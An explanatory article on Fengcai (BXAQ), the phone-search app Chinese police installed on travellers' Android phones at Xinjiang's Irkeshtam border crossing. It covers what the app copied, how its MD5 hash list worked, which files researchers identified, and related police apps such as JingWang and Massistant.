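# Fengcai (BXAQ), the phone-search app used at Xinjiang's border with Kyrgyzstan

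## The phone inspection at the Irkeshtam crossing and how the app was found

Fengcai, also called BXAQ, is an Android app that Chinese border police installed on the phones of people entering Xinjiang, in north-west China, from Kyrgyzstan. It copied text messages, contacts and call records, and searched the phone for any of 73,315 listed files. Five news organisations revealed it together on 2 July 2019: the Guardian, the New York Times, the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, the German public broadcaster NDR, and Motherboard, Vice's technology site. The name, 蜂采 in Chinese, joins the characters for "bee" and "to gather" and suggests bees collecting pollen.

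### Xinjiang and the road from Kyrgyzstan

Xinjiang has about 22 million inhabitants, many of them Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reported that since late 2016 the Chinese government had subjected the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims to mass arbitrary detention, forced political indoctrination and restrictions on movement. It cited credible estimates of up to one million people in "political education" camps. The US State Department estimated up to two million, according to CNN's *Chinese government loads surveillance app onto phones of visitors to Xinjiang* (2019). The Chinese government described the camps as voluntary vocational training centres. From 2017 it also collected DNA and other biometric data from millions of residents.

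Authorities in Xinjiang had already put an app called JingWang, which also looked for particular files, on the phones of Uyghur residents. In July 2019, Motherboard and its partners reported that foreigners were now subject to the same kind of policing. Motherboard stressed that copying a tourist's messages is in no way comparable to the treatment of the Uyghurs.

Irkeshtam is one of two road crossings between Xinjiang and Kyrgyzstan. At the other, Torugart, foreigners had to hire a Chinese guide, according to *China* (2017) on the travel blog Against the Compass. Irkeshtam was therefore cheaper and busier, and it was the only one open to independent travellers. On the Chinese side, the border checks are spread along a long road. The blogger, who was leaving China, got an exit stamp in the town of Ulugqat, about 130 km before the border, and then passed through several checkpoints. Few of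 Xinjiang's visitors use this road, because most come from elsewhere in China, according to *Chinese surveillance app* (2019), a memo by CERT-EU, the computer-security team of the EU institutions. Chinese authorities counted 100 million visits to Xinjiang a year.

An Android app comes as a single installer file called an APK. Most people get their apps through the Google Play store, but anyone holding an unlocked phone can install an APK directly, which is called sideloading. Fengcai searched phones for particular files, but it held only the files' hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and altering a file changes its hash. Nobody can deduce a file's content from its hash, as the computer-security professor Thorsten Holz pointed out in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Code in Chinese surveillance app analysed*. Having a copy of the app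 was therefore not enough to learn what the police were looking for.

### What happened to the phones

People arriving from Kyrgyzstan went through several stages of security in what Motherboard described as a clean, sterile environment among bare mountains. One traveller said the whole process took around half a day. During it, officers told everyone to unlock their phones and hand them over. According to Silicon UK's *Chinese Border Guards Install Spy App On Tourist Phones*, they then took the phones and cameras into a separate room, where the owners could not see what was done with them.

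Officers sideloaded Fengcai onto Android phones and granted the permissions it requested. *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "BXAQ"* (2019), an audit by the Berlin security-testing firm Cure53, describes a single screen with three functions: scan, upload and uninstall. When the app starts, it prompts the user to change the Wi-Fi settings. From this and the code, Cure53 inferred that the officer probably connected the phone to a police hotspot, ran the scan, sent the results to a nearby server and pressed uninstall. Uninstalling deletes the copied data from the phone and makes it forget the police network. Cure53 had no witness and imagined the officer doing this in a car, whereas travellers described a separate room, but the sequence is the same in both places.

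According to CERT-EU, travellers got their phones back after about an hour, apparently untouched. Officers also photographed travellers' phones next to their passports. TechNadu's *Chinese Border Officials Are Installing a Spyware App on Smartphones* explains the photographs as proof that the phone had been through the procedure. That is plausible, but a photograph could equally be used to link a phone to a name.

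iPhones got different treatment, and much less is known about it. Fengcai does not run on them. Officers instead connected each iPhone by a USB cable to a hand-held device, whose purpose CNN called unclear. The Süddeutsche Zeitung's reporter saw machines at the border that appeared to be for searching iPhones. Other outlets were more definite than this evidence allows. The German technology blog Basic Thinking (2019) wrote that the device carried out the search, and TechNadu called it an unlocking device, which is odd given that the owners had already unlocked their phones. No analyst is known to have examined one of these readers. What they copied, and whether they looked for the same files as Fengcai, is a matter of guesswork.

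CERT-EU and TechNadu reported that holders of Chinese passports went through the same inspection. This corrects a memo that Cure53 received in March 2019, which said the app was put "specifically on the phones of foreigners". Basic Thinking noted that officers could inspect anyone who entered by this road, without any grounds for suspicion.

### From a reader's tip to publication

The investigation began when a reader of the Süddeutsche Zeitung told the newspaper that travellers had to give up their unlocked phones at the border so that an official could install an app. A tip of this kind is hard to check if the officials clean up after themselves, and usually they did. On some phones, however, they had failed to remove the app, and CERT-EU attributed its discovery to that lapse. A tourist who had crossed the border gave a copy to the Süddeutsche Zeitung and Motherboard. (The tourist may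 or may not have been the reader who sent the tip.)

A reporter from the Süddeutsche Zeitung then made the crossing too and came out of it with the same app on their phone. This is the most valuable testimony in the case because it links the app to the border. If the only copy had come from an anonymous tourist, a sceptic could suppose that the tourist had picked it up in Kashgar or been given it by an activist.

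The Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that funds work on internet freedom, gave the app's APK to specialists at Cure53 and asked whether anyone had analysed it before and, if not, what it could do. Cure53 spent ten days examining it in late March 2019, more than three months before the public heard of the app.

The German members of the team went to Holz. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Operation Honey Bee* lists them as the broadcasters NDR and WDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Holz and his doctoral student Moritz Contag analyzed the app and two helper programs inside it that existed only as machine code, the binary instructions a processor runs. One of the helper programs contained the list of hashes. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, looked up the hashes in VirusTotal, a large online database of files, and the Bochum researchers later downloaded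 some of the files it had found. Together, the two groups matched more than 1,300 files to the hashes. Other sources brought the total to more than 2,000.

The Süddeutsche Zeitung supplied the tip, made the crossing, and shared the tourist's copy of the app with Motherboard. NDR helped bring in the Bochum researchers, and its reporters Svea Eckert and Jan Lukas Strozyk worked out what kinds of material the officers were looking for. The Guardian did some technical analysis of its own and, with the New York Times, helped commission the outside analyses and go through the recovered files. Motherboard put the APK online for public download, which is unusual in reporting on police software and lets people check claims about the code without having to trust the journalists.

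### How far the testimony reaches

The eyewitness evidence is thin, consisting of accounts from a handful of unnamed travellers and one journalist. CNN could not verify the story independently. The many articles that followed in July 2019 add almost nothing to this evidence, because CNN, CERT-EU, Silicon UK, TechNadu and Basic Thinking were all relaying the same joint investigation. CERT-EU described its sources as "publicly available information".

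The testimony and the code support each other, and their agreement would be hard to fake. The travellers said officers took their unlocked phones away for a while and then returned them. Cure53 analysed the APK and concluded that a police officer operates the app while holding the phone, within range of a local server, and then deletes it. Cure53 had been briefed on the app's suspected use, so its analysis was not blind, but the uninstall button and the command that erases the police Wi-Fi network are in the code regardless of the briefing.

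It is much harder to say how common the practice was. Every confirmed installation was on an Android phone, and people could find the app only if an officer had failed to delete it, so the known cases can't be used to estimate how many phones officers searched. Better evidence that the searches were routine comes from Kyrgyzstan, where travel agents and an information centre were warning customers that something might happen to their phones. They are unlikely to have done so because of a single incident.

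The partners also differed on where the app was used. The Guardian reported its use only at the Kyrgyz border, while the New York Times wrote of travellers entering Xinjiang by land from Central Asia, which would include Kazakhstan and Tajikistan. Motherboard referred to "certain Chinese borders" but described only the one with Kyrgyzstan. The narrower account is more reliable, because the tourist and the reporter both crossed from Kyrgyzstan and there is no comparable evidence of installations at other borders. The blog Basic Thinking openly speculated that the authorities could extend the system to airports.

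### Whether the installation was secret

CNN and CERT-EU both wrote that border police installed the app "secretly". The word is half right.

Fengcai is visible on the phone's app screen, where it has the default icon that Android gives any app whose developer has not supplied one. Software built to spy on someone over weeks or months would normally be hidden. Some travellers also expected the officers to install something. "We thought it was a GPS tracker," one said in a passage that the security company Bitdefender reproduced, adding that the travel company had been "pretty sure" the officers would install it.

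People whose phones were taken said that officers gave them no warning or explanation. The officers did not ask permission, and they installed the app out of the owners' sight. Some travellers had heard a rumour in Kyrgyzstan that the app tracked a phone's location, but it copied the phone's messages. The app's visible icon is also weaker evidence of openness than it seems. Cure53 explains that the app didn't need a disguise because it was meant to be on the phone only while an officer held it. Owners would never have seen the icon if officers had always followed the procedure and deleted the app before returning the phone.

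The police hid the installation and its purpose from travellers but made no effort to hide the app itself. "Without explanation or consent" therefore describes this better than "secretly". Motherboard wrote that travellers were "forced to install" the app, which correctly conveys the compulsion but suggests that they knew what they were agreeing to.

### Accounts from later years

Reliable, dated accounts of phone checks at Irkeshtam or Torugart after 2019 are hard to find. Irkeshtam is in use and growing. Xinhua's *China's westernmost border port goes 24/7 to boost Central Asia trade* (2025) announced a trial of round-the-clock freight clearance there from 1 June 2025.

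Travellers' reports from these years are mostly about other things. JB's Trails' *Update 61 (May 2024)* (2024), the diary of a motorcycle tour, describes leaving China by Irkeshtam. The riders' luggage was X-rayed at a customs post about 120 km from the border, and they then waited for hours at immigration. However, the 2019 inspections were of people entering China, not leaving it. The video description in Ander's *Irkeshtam Pass* (2025) is more relevant. It mentions that foreigners report bag checks, intense questioning "and even phone searches", but it names no traveller, dates no search and does not mention an app. At most, it suggests that officers there still look at phones, by hand or otherwise.

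Chinese police have acquired newer tools for the same job. ThaiCERT's *China Uses "Massistant" Tool to Extract Data from Seized Mobile Devices* describes one such app, which officials typically use where they inspect devices, including at border crossings. Massistant works with a computer connected to the phone and removes itself when the officer unplugs the USB cable, so officers do not have to remember to uninstall it. ThaiCERT does not say that Massistant is used at Irkeshtam, and it is unknown whether Fengcai is still in use there.

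## What the app copied from a phone and where it sent the data

Officers searched phones out of their owners' sight, so the evidence for what Fengcai did to a phone comes from people who later analyzed the app. Two groups published their findings: Cure53, working for the Open Technology Fund, and Moritz Contag and Thorsten Holz at Ruhr-Universität Bochum, working with the German newsrooms.

### The two analyses

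For its report dated 25 March 2019, Cure53 decompiled the APK, turning the code a phone runs back into something close to what a programmer wrote, and read the result. It also ran the app and examined the file the app produced, while avoiding anything that might alert the people maintaining it. In *Chinese Police & CloudPets* (2019), a conference talk, former Cure53 team leader Abraham Aranguren said the testers usually sent an app's traffic through Tor, an anonymity network, so that Chinese police servers would not see where it came from.

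*Analyzing MobileHunter*, by Contag and Holz, takes its title from a name in the app's code. They also tested the app on a Huawei P10, a phone a traveller might carry. Cure53 may have used an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. One folder name in its published output is fifteen zeros, where a real phone's fifteen-digit identifier would probably appear.

Motherboard wrote that the reporting team, the Guardian and the New York Times had commissioned the technical analyses, but Cure53 said the Open Technology Fund had requested and paid for its audit. The two groups thus had different clients and worked separately, so their agreement is good evidence of what the code does. It can't rule out a doctored copy, since two competent teams with the same altered app would describe the same alterations. The Süddeutsche Zeitung reporter's border crossing addresses that possibility, because the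 reporter came back with the same app.

### One scan from start to finish

An Android app needs permission to read a phone's messages, contacts and call records. The owner normally grants it by tapping a prompt, but at Irkeshtam an officer held the unlocked phone and did this instead. Fengcai requests more permissions than JingWang, the app that Xinjiang's residents had to install, and Cure53 found that the permissions Fengcai requests were enough for its purposes. Fengcai does not need root access, the complete control over a phone which even the owner doesn't normally have on Android.

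The officer then connects the phone to the police Wi-Fi. One of the app's internal names contains "wifiserver", and the Open Technology Fund wanted to know whether strangers nearby could also get data from the phone. Cure53 found no code that would open a hotspot, and the phone just joins a network that someone else runs.

Pressing the scan button makes the app collect the phone's records and run helper programs included in its APK. One of them, Wifiscan, computes the MD5 hash of every file in the phone's shared storage, where Android keeps photos, downloads and documents, and compares it with the file list. Fengcai saves the results in its private folder and bundles them into a scan report, a ZIP file with no password.

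The upload button sends the scan report to 192.168.43.1, port 8080. Addresses that begin with 192.168 work only inside a local network, so the receiving server was on the officers' own Wi-Fi. Android phones of those years used this same address when they shared their connection, so the server may have been another Android device. In the Guardian article *Chinese border guards put secret surveillance app on tourists' phones*, Osborne and Cutler (2019) reported that the server was at the border office, but they could not establish where the data went from there or how long anyone kept it.

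The app uploads the data over HTTP, which is unencrypted, so anyone able to read the traffic on that Wi-Fi network could copy a traveller's whole text history. The network presumably had a password, because the app deletes the network's login details when the officer uninstalls it. An eavesdropper would have needed that password and had to be within radio range, which limits the risk at a mountain border post.

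Cure53 also found that the app contains code for HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP, but that this code accepts any certificate from any server. A phone uses the certificate to check that it has reached the right server. Without that check, an impostor could intercept the connection and read everything sent over it. The app also passes the path of the phone's storage folder to the system's command line. If the folder's name contained commands, the app could run them, although an attacker would first have to modify Android itself. This sloppiness fits a tool meant for a few minutes' use on a network the police controlled.

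Uninstalling the app leaves one encrypted file, cjlog.txt, in the phone's shared storage. It contains the time of the last scan and a number that the app never uses. Cure53 thought the file might be used for comparison in future scans. An officer at a later checkpoint could, for example, see that colleagues had already searched the phone.

The file is also useful to the phone's owner. A helper program inside the APK decrypts it, and Motherboard put the APK online, so a traveller who got back an apparently clean phone could in principle look for cjlog.txt and read off when the scan took place. (Not finding it proves little, since anyone can delete it.)

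### The contents of the scan report

Cure53 compiled its list of the copied data from the app's code and a scan report the app generated. The app copies all stored text messages, contacts and calendar entries, and the call log, including the numbers dialled and their country codes. Cure53 noted that someone could use the calls and messages to draw conclusions about visits to foreign countries.

The scan report also describes the phone itself. It gives the IMEI, a number that identifies the handset, and the IMSI, which identifies the SIM card. It also lists the phone number, the serial number, the hardware addresses of the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips, processor details, and whether the phone is rooted. Fengcai records the current cell tower as well, which shows anyone who opens the report elsewhere where the scan took place.

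Fengcai records every installed app in a separate list, with its name, location on the phone and MD5 hash. The Open Technology Fund asked whether Fengcai looked for messengers with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read messages. Fengcai does not single out these messengers, but it lists them along with every other app. The report would therefore show that a traveller had WhatsApp, but would not include their WhatsApp chats. Having the app could itself draw suspicion in Xinjiang, where Human Rights Watch found that a different police app labels 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and Viber.

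Fengcai also looks for the phone owner's account names in data left by certain Chinese apps. According to Aranguren, it unpacks a helper program called GetVirAccount during installation. The helper reads a settings file that lists particular apps and where each one leaves its data in shared storage, then searches those places for phone numbers and login names. Cure53 also lists email addresses. The helper collects only data that any app with storage permission can read.

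GetVirAccount did not copy passwords, so the police could not use its results to log in as the traveller. It also left out WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, where a trader or long-term visitor was most likely to have an account. Ruhr-Universität Bochum listed "social media accounts used" among the contents of the scan report, which means the names of accounts rather than access to them.

### Emails, backdoors and later tracking

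Cure53's list of what Fengcai copied includes email addresses, found by the helper that looks for account names, but no mailbox contents. Motherboard and Ruhr-Universität Bochum don't mention emails in their summaries either. The most common error about the app is to say that it copied emails. Osborne and Cutler wrote that it "extracts emails, texts and contacts", and three days later CERT-EU listed "email messages" among the data it appeared to take.

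The shorter list, which does not include emails, seems more reliable because Android mail apps normally keep messages in private storage. Another app cannot open that storage without root access, and Fengcai searches files only in shared storage. The Guardian did some analysis of its own and may have had evidence it did not publish, but more probably "email addresses" was changed to "emails" by mistake at some point between the lab analysis and the news report.

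Some travellers found the app still on their phones. Cure53 found no backdoor that would let somebody get into the phone later. The app scans when a person presses the button, and nothing in its design suggests that it also scans in the background. A leftover copy could not have sent data to the police anyway, because the upload address connects to their server only while the phone is on their Wi-Fi.

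A phone transmits its IMEI and IMSI to whatever mobile network it uses, so police who kept both numbers and have access to the operators' records could follow a traveller for as long as that phone and SIM card stay in use, even after the app is removed. Human Rights Watch found that Xinjiang's police were already tracking residents through their phones' location data. Nobody has shown that the police tracked anyone with numbers collected at Irkeshtam, and Osborne and Cutler reported no evidence of it.

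### Cure53's human-rights ratings

The Open Technology Fund wanted to know whether the app violated human rights, so Cure53 graded its findings by how strongly the evidence pointed to a violation. "Proven" means that the code and the app's observed activity clearly indicate a violation, and "evident" means that the code strongly suggests one. "Assumed" means that Cure53 saw indications of a violation but did not know the wider context, and "unclear" means that it could not confirm an initial suspicion.

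Cure53 gave its top grade to two of its five findings, the app's collection of data and its unprotected transmission of that data to a local server. It rated both the hashing of files and the app's relationship to other police apps "assumed". It rated backdoors "unclear", which by its own definition means that no violation can be assumed, and it states clearly that it found no backdoor.

A bigger difficulty is that the scale combines the question of whether the app does something with the question of whether doing it violates anyone's rights. Cure53 had used the same scale a few months earlier in *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP" 12.2018* (2018), its audit of the app Xinjiang police use to enter data about residents. It marked a form on which officers can report explosive materials and tools as "proven". Cure53 had proven that the form exists, but few lawyers would call such a form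 a violation in itself. The grading was also a little inconsistent, since the audit's introduction counts four proven violations while its headings mark three as proven and one as evident.

Cure53 used the European Convention on Human Rights as its legal standard. China is not a party to the Convention, so its border police are not legally bound by it and travellers could not take them to the court in Strasbourg. The Convention can still serve as a moral standard, and copying all of someone's text messages plainly interferes with the private life and correspondence that Article 8 protects. But Article 8 allows interference that has a basis in law and is necessary for aims such as national security or preventing crime. To decide whether a search met those conditions, a court would look at the officers' legal powers, their reasons for searching that person and the safeguards on the data, none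 of which are in the app's installation file (APK).

Cure53 seems to have partly recognised the problem. It concluded that under the Convention the practice "can be considered a human rights violation", but then said it would take no part in final judgments from "legal, social or political standpoints". The disclaimer is the better guide, so "proven" is best read as a finding about the software, and both findings stand on that reading.

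The legal case against the border searches needs support other than a European treaty. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Motherboard that the searches were "mass, and unlawful surveillance". Human Rights Watch's study of the system used to monitor residents based its argument on Chinese law and internationally guaranteed rights, which are a more natural basis for judging Chinese police.

### Other police apps that search or record people

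Reports about Fengcai often mention it alongside JingWang and IJOP, and Chinese police have other tools for copying phones. The apps differ most in whose phone they run on and where the data goes.

| App | Whose phone, and who operates it | What it takes | Where the data goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fengcai | Traveller's phone, in an officer's hands | Texts, contacts, calls, calendar, app list, some account names, identifiers, file matches | Server on the officers' Wi-Fi |
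| JingWang | Resident's phone, in the resident's hands | Phone and SIM identifiers, details of matching files | Server on the public internet |
| IJOP app | Officer's phone | What the officer enters about people, plus nearby Wi-Fi networks | Central police system |
| MFSocket and Massistant | Phone taken from its owner, in an officer's hands | Texts, contacts, location, images, audio, some messenger data | Police computer |

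JingWang is the app most similar to Fengcai in that it also searches a phone for listed files, but it collects much less data. The Open Technology Fund published an audit of the version in circulation in September and October 2017. That version searches shared storage for 19 types of file, mostly audio, video, images and text, whereas Fengcai hashes every file there. JingWang shows the owner any file it flags as dangerous and prompts them to delete it. It uploads the phone's identifiers and the names, sizes and hashes of any matching files. It does not copy text messages or contacts.

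The Open Technology Fund's audit of JingWang shows that the app records details of every file of the 19 types on the phone but sends out only descriptions of the matches. The code in the audit does not support the claim in a blog post by the Fund, quoted in BuzzFeed News' *China Is Forcing People To Download An App*, that every file on the phone would go to an unknown entity.

Cure53 judged Fengcai more intrusive than JingWang. The amount of private material Fengcai copies supports that judgment. Cure53 may have based it instead on the fact that police do not need a citizen's consent to install Fengcai, but this is a weaker reason because residents had no real choice about JingWang either. Police checked phones on the street to make sure they had JingWang, according to Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs in China Forced to Install Surveillance App*. JingWang, however, was meant to stay on a resident's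 phone, and it could download new hashes from its server and search again each time the owner opened it.

The letters "bxaq", Fengcai's other name, appear in the address of the server to which JingWang sent its data, and the Open Technology Fund told Cure53 in a memo that Fengcai was hosted on the same server as JingWang and IJOP. This suggests that the same people distributed the apps, but it does not show that scan reports from the border were sent to that server. Aranguren's slides list a JingWang server's address as IJOP's, but both the Cure53 report and the Fund's audit identify that address as JingWang's.

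Officers use the app for the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to fill in forms about people, with entries ranging from blood type to political views, and to receive orders to investigate people the central system has flagged. Unlike Fengcai, the IJOP app does not search phones. Fengcai could have supplied such a system with contacts and identifiers, but neither analysis traced a connection between the two.

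The closest parallel to Fengcai is MFSocket, an app that people in Beijing and Shanghai said police had installed on their phones. The journalist Muyi Xiao drew attention to their posts in June 2019, days before the border story broke. The French security researcher Baptiste Robert then examined the app and found 48 samples, signed with three different certificates, two of which named Meiya Pico, a Chinese maker of forensic equipment. OSINT Brasil's *MFSocket* (2021) reproduces his analysis. Meiya Pico did not respond to questions, according to the South China Morning Post's *What you need to know about Meiya Pico*. The company has since become state-owned, according to The Record's *Chinese firm tied to Uyghur rights abuses now training Tibet police*.

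MFSocket has no icon on the phone's app screen because nobody needs to open the app by hand. An officer connects the phone to a Windows computer, and police software on the computer installs the app and sends it commands through port 10102. The app can send the computer texts, contacts, call records, calendar entries, location, images, audio files and Telegram contacts. When the officer unplugs the cable, the app uninstalls itself. Robert did not describe a list of wanted files in MFSocket, so any search for such files would have to happen on the computer.

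Lookout (2025), a report by an American mobile-security company, describes Massistant as the presumed successor to MFSocket, based on samples from mid-2019 to early 2023. The two apps have the same icon, use the same port and share much of their code. Massistant also collects data from the messaging apps Signal and Letstalk, whereas Fengcai only recorded that such apps were installed. It can click through some of a phone's security prompts by itself, and its latest version can connect over Wi-Fi as well as by cable. Its on-screen warning against closing it during a search comes in Chinese and American English. People in China have posted questions online about a Massistant app they found on their phones after police had handled the devices, so automatic removal has apparently failed at times.

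## Which files the app searched for

Fengcai copied the same kinds of records from every phone it scanned, but it searched only for particular files. The list of those files is therefore the best evidence of what the border police hoped to find. The app stores the list in an encrypted file called bk_samples.bin. The list has 73,315 entries, each with only a file's size and MD5 hash, so decrypting it does not reveal any file names.

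### How the app matched files

The helper program Wifiscan decrypts the file list and then searches the phone's shared storage folder by folder. It checks whether each file has the same size in bytes as any entry on the list. If so, it computes the file's MD5 hash and compares it with the hash in that entry. If the hashes also match, the app logs a hit and beeps.

This order of steps comes from Contag and Holz, who worked through the helper program's machine code. Cure53 wrote instead that the app hashes every file in shared storage, as did Ruhr-Universität Bochum in its press release. Contag and Holz's version is more detailed and makes more sense, because a phone can look up a file's size almost instantly but has to read the whole file to hash it, and officers had a queue of travellers to get through. Both versions would produce the same hits.

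Cure53 printed one entry from the list as an example, for a file of 135,510,055 bytes with the hash E624931E72EB7D0736B8E43BE9BBA4B6. At about 136 megabytes, the file could well be a video, but Cure53 could not tell. If a traveller had an exact copy renamed "holiday", Wifiscan would hash it because the size matched, get the same hash and report a hit. The new name would make no difference because the hash depends only on the file's contents.

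If the traveller's copy has one extra byte at the end, making it 135,510,056 bytes long, Wifiscan never hashes it unless some other entry happens to have that size. If someone instead changes a byte in the middle without changing the length, the file passes the size test, but its hash is completely different, so the app ignores it. A person watching the three copies would probably see no difference between them.

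A match means, for practical purposes, that the phone held the listed file, because two different files are extremely unlikely to share an MD5 hash by accident. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. Checking 10,000 files on a phone against 73,315 hashes takes about 7.3 × 10^8 comparisons, and the chance of even one accidental match is about 2 in 10^30. The size check lowers that chance further. People can deliberately construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, but that would matter here only if the maker of a listed file had done so.

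The app only checks whether files on the phone match those on a list compiled by the police. It does not interpret their contents, so it cannot recognise an Islamic State flag or a verse of the Quran. It would miss an execution video made after the list was compiled, and it would flag a jihadi magazine on the list whether the phone belonged to a terrorism researcher or a recruit.

Exact matching also misses many copies of the files on the list. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a study of Facebook's image-matching software, describes how pictures and videos pick up watermarks or change format as people share them, sometimes only because a service converts them automatically. Each altered version has a new hash. Investigators often use the same kind of matching to find child abuse images, and according to *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022), changing a single bit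 of a file defeats it. Fengcai does not use perceptual hashing, the alternative discussed in both papers, which matches images that look alike. Police who rely on MD5 can only add each new version of a video as they find it, so the 73,315 files may well represent far fewer separate videos, songs and books.

### How researchers identified the files

Nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash, since MD5 reduces the 135,510,055 bytes of the example above to 16. To identify an entry, a researcher has to obtain a candidate file, hash it and check whether the result is on the list. Cure53 did not identify any entries this way during its audit and said it was unclear what the police counted as forbidden.

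Citizen Lab got its matches by searching for MD5 hashes on VirusTotal, a free service that runs more than 70 antivirus scanners and similar tools on any file a user submits. VirusTotal keeps its reports, and anyone can enter a file's hash to find the report if somebody has submitted the file before. According to Motherboard, the journalists also found other copies of files online and used them to verify what sort of material the app was looking for.

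Two more specialists added to the total. SBS's *China snares tourists' phones in surveillance dragnet by adding secret app*, a reprint of the New York Times story, names them as Vinny Troia, founder of the security company NightLion Security, and York Yannikos of the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology, a German research centre. The article does not explain how they did so.

Published counts of the files differ slightly. Motherboard reported about 1,300 and credited Citizen Lab with finding them in VirusTotal. The New York Times reported roughly 1,400, also from Citizen Lab. Ruhr-Universität Bochum wrote that its own team had identified more than 1,300. These are almost certainly the same files, counted at different stages or by different people, so adding the figures together would count files more than once. The gap between 1,300 and 1,400 may exist because some files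 were found only as records and never obtained, but none of the partners explained it.

The 1,400 files make up 1.9 per cent of the list, and the 2,000 or so identified from all sources make up 2.7 per cent. Nobody had identified the other 71,300 or so entries when the story came out.

### What the identified files contained

Most of the identified files concerned Islamist terrorism. SBS lists Islamic State recruitment material in several languages, books by jihadi figures, recordings of jihadi anthems, pictures of executions, and instructions for derailing trains and building homemade weapons. Motherboard mentions *Rumiyah*, an Islamic State magazine. Police in many countries would want to know about a traveller carrying bomb-making instructions, and a list of only such files would have caused much less controversy.

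The list also included ordinary religious and educational material. It had books on Arabic grammar, scanned pages from an Arabic dictionary, and Quran verses recited by well-known clerics, which many practising Muslims might have on their phones. An official notice from 2017 helps to explain the Quran recordings. It told residents of Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, to install another app, JingWang, and according to Motherboard's *China Residents Forced To Install Surveillance App*, it said JingWang would detect "terrorist and illegal religious" material. The authorities' phone searches were therefore not limited to terrorism. The dictionary is harder to explain, unless police treated an interest in Arabic as religious.

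Some entries had no connection with Islam. The Chinese government regards the Dalai Lama as a separatist, which explains why the list included his writings and a photograph of him. Three others are harder to explain.

One of the files the app searched for was *The Syrian Jihad*, a history of Syria's civil war by Charles Lister, who runs the counter-terrorism programme at the Middle East Institute, an American think tank. Lister told Motherboard this was news to him. He suspected that the word "jihad" in the title was enough to get the book listed. He also suggested that Beijing might be sensitive about its brief discussion of the Turkistan Islamic Party's role in Syria, though he had briefed Chinese officials on these matters himself and knew of no problem they had with him.

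The second is a summary of *The 33 Strategies of War*, in which the American author Robert Greene applies military strategy to everyday life. "It's a bit of a mystery to me," Greene told the New York Times. The third is "Cause and Effect", a song by the Japanese grindcore band Unholy Grave. The band did not answer an email about it. Motherboard noted that the band also has a song called "Taiwan: Another China", which would annoy Beijing. Because that song is not the one on the list, it could explain the listing only if the police objected to the band as a whole.

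Police may also have sometimes added everything they found on a suspect's phone or computer, which would explain why the list includes a metal song and a summary of a self-help book. This is a guess, like the other explanations, and nobody has produced evidence for it.

### Whether the identified files are typical

None of the news reports broke the 2,000 files down by category, so the finding can't be stated more precisely than "most". It also applies only to the identified files. The New York Times stated this limit, but Vinny Troia's *China Surveillance of Tourist Phones for Objectionable Media*, a short note on his website, describes the material in general as apparently "mostly terroristic in nature".

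Terrorist material is probably over-represented among the two thousand identified files, because they are not a random sample of the list. A random sample of that size would give the share of terrorist material on the whole list to within about two percentage points. These are the files that researchers were able to find, mostly because somebody had once submitted them to VirusTotal. VirusTotal's *How it works* describes a service for detecting malicious content, to which people send files through its website, through browser extensions or by automated script. A security analyst would want to scan a PDF from an extremist website before opening it, but a recording of a sermon that Uyghur families passed from phone to phone is less likely to be submitted. English-language books such as Lister's may also be over-represented.

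The identified files prove that the list included harmless material, but they can't show how much. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of the 2,000 identified files were terrorist material. That would be 1,200 files, or 1.6 per cent of the list. The share for the whole list could then be anywhere from 1.6 per cent, if none of the other 71,315 files were terrorist material, to 98.9 per cent, if all of them were.

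### The Urumqi police list

A leak later supplied many of the missing file names. In 2019 the American news site The Intercept obtained a 52-gigabyte police database from Xinjiang with more than 1,600 tables. It belonged to iTap, a surveillance system the company Landasoft had built for the Urumqi police. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analysed a previously unreported part of the database, a list of about 50,000 multimedia files that the police deemed "violent and terrorist". The list dates from March 2018 and gives each file's name, type, size and MD5 hash.

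All but 29 of the files on the Urumqi list are also on Fengcai's, so about two thirds of Fengcai's entries have a known file name. Only 2.7 per cent were identified in 2019. A name is weaker evidence than the file itself because it can be wrong or meaningless.

Human Rights Watch found that the hashes also match those in JingWang, and concluded that the police used one master list for both apps. This clarifies a 2019 Motherboard report that Fengcai's list overlapped "somewhat, but not entirely" with JingWang's list of about 47,000 hashes. If JingWang's list was essentially the Urumqi list, Fengcai searched for nearly everything that JingWang did, plus more than 20,000 other files.

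Human Rights Watch inferred from the extra entries that police had added over 21,000 files between 2018 and 2019. (Subtracting 50,000 from Fengcai's 73,314 different hashes gives about 23,000, but the organisation rounded some of its figures to protect the source of the leak.) The list probably did grow, but some of the difference could also come from file types. The Urumqi list consists of photos, audio and video, and JingWang did not check PDFs, whereas the files identified from Fengcai's list include PDFs. Some of the extra entries may therefore be documents that the police had objected to all along.

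The file names and police labels show a wider range of material than the 2019 sample did. The material includes beheadings and torture by Mexican drug cartels and Chechen fighters as well as by Islamic State. It also includes Uyghur-language broadcasts by Radio Free Asia, material involving the exile group World Uyghur Congress, and *The Gate of Heavenly Peace*, a documentary about the Tiananmen Square protests and the massacre that ended them. The police also listed wedding songs and two episodes of a popular Chinese travel show that refer to the war in Syria. Fengcai searched for all but 29 of these files.

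Another table in the database appears to hold JingWang's search results, because its format exactly matches the output the Open Technology Fund had described. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, JingWang made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones. It found about 1,000 different files from the list, on some 1,400 phones. Human Rights Watch sorted the files and the phones by type of material.

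| Kind of material | Share of the 1,000 files found | Share of the 1,400 phones with hits |
|---|---|---|
| Common religious material | 57% | 12% |
| Violent or gruesome | Nearly 9% | Nearly 42% |
| Calls for violence | 4% | 4% |
| Openly political | No figure | 6% |
| Not identifiable | 28% | 48% |

The shares of phones add up to more than 100 per cent because one phone can hold several kinds of file.

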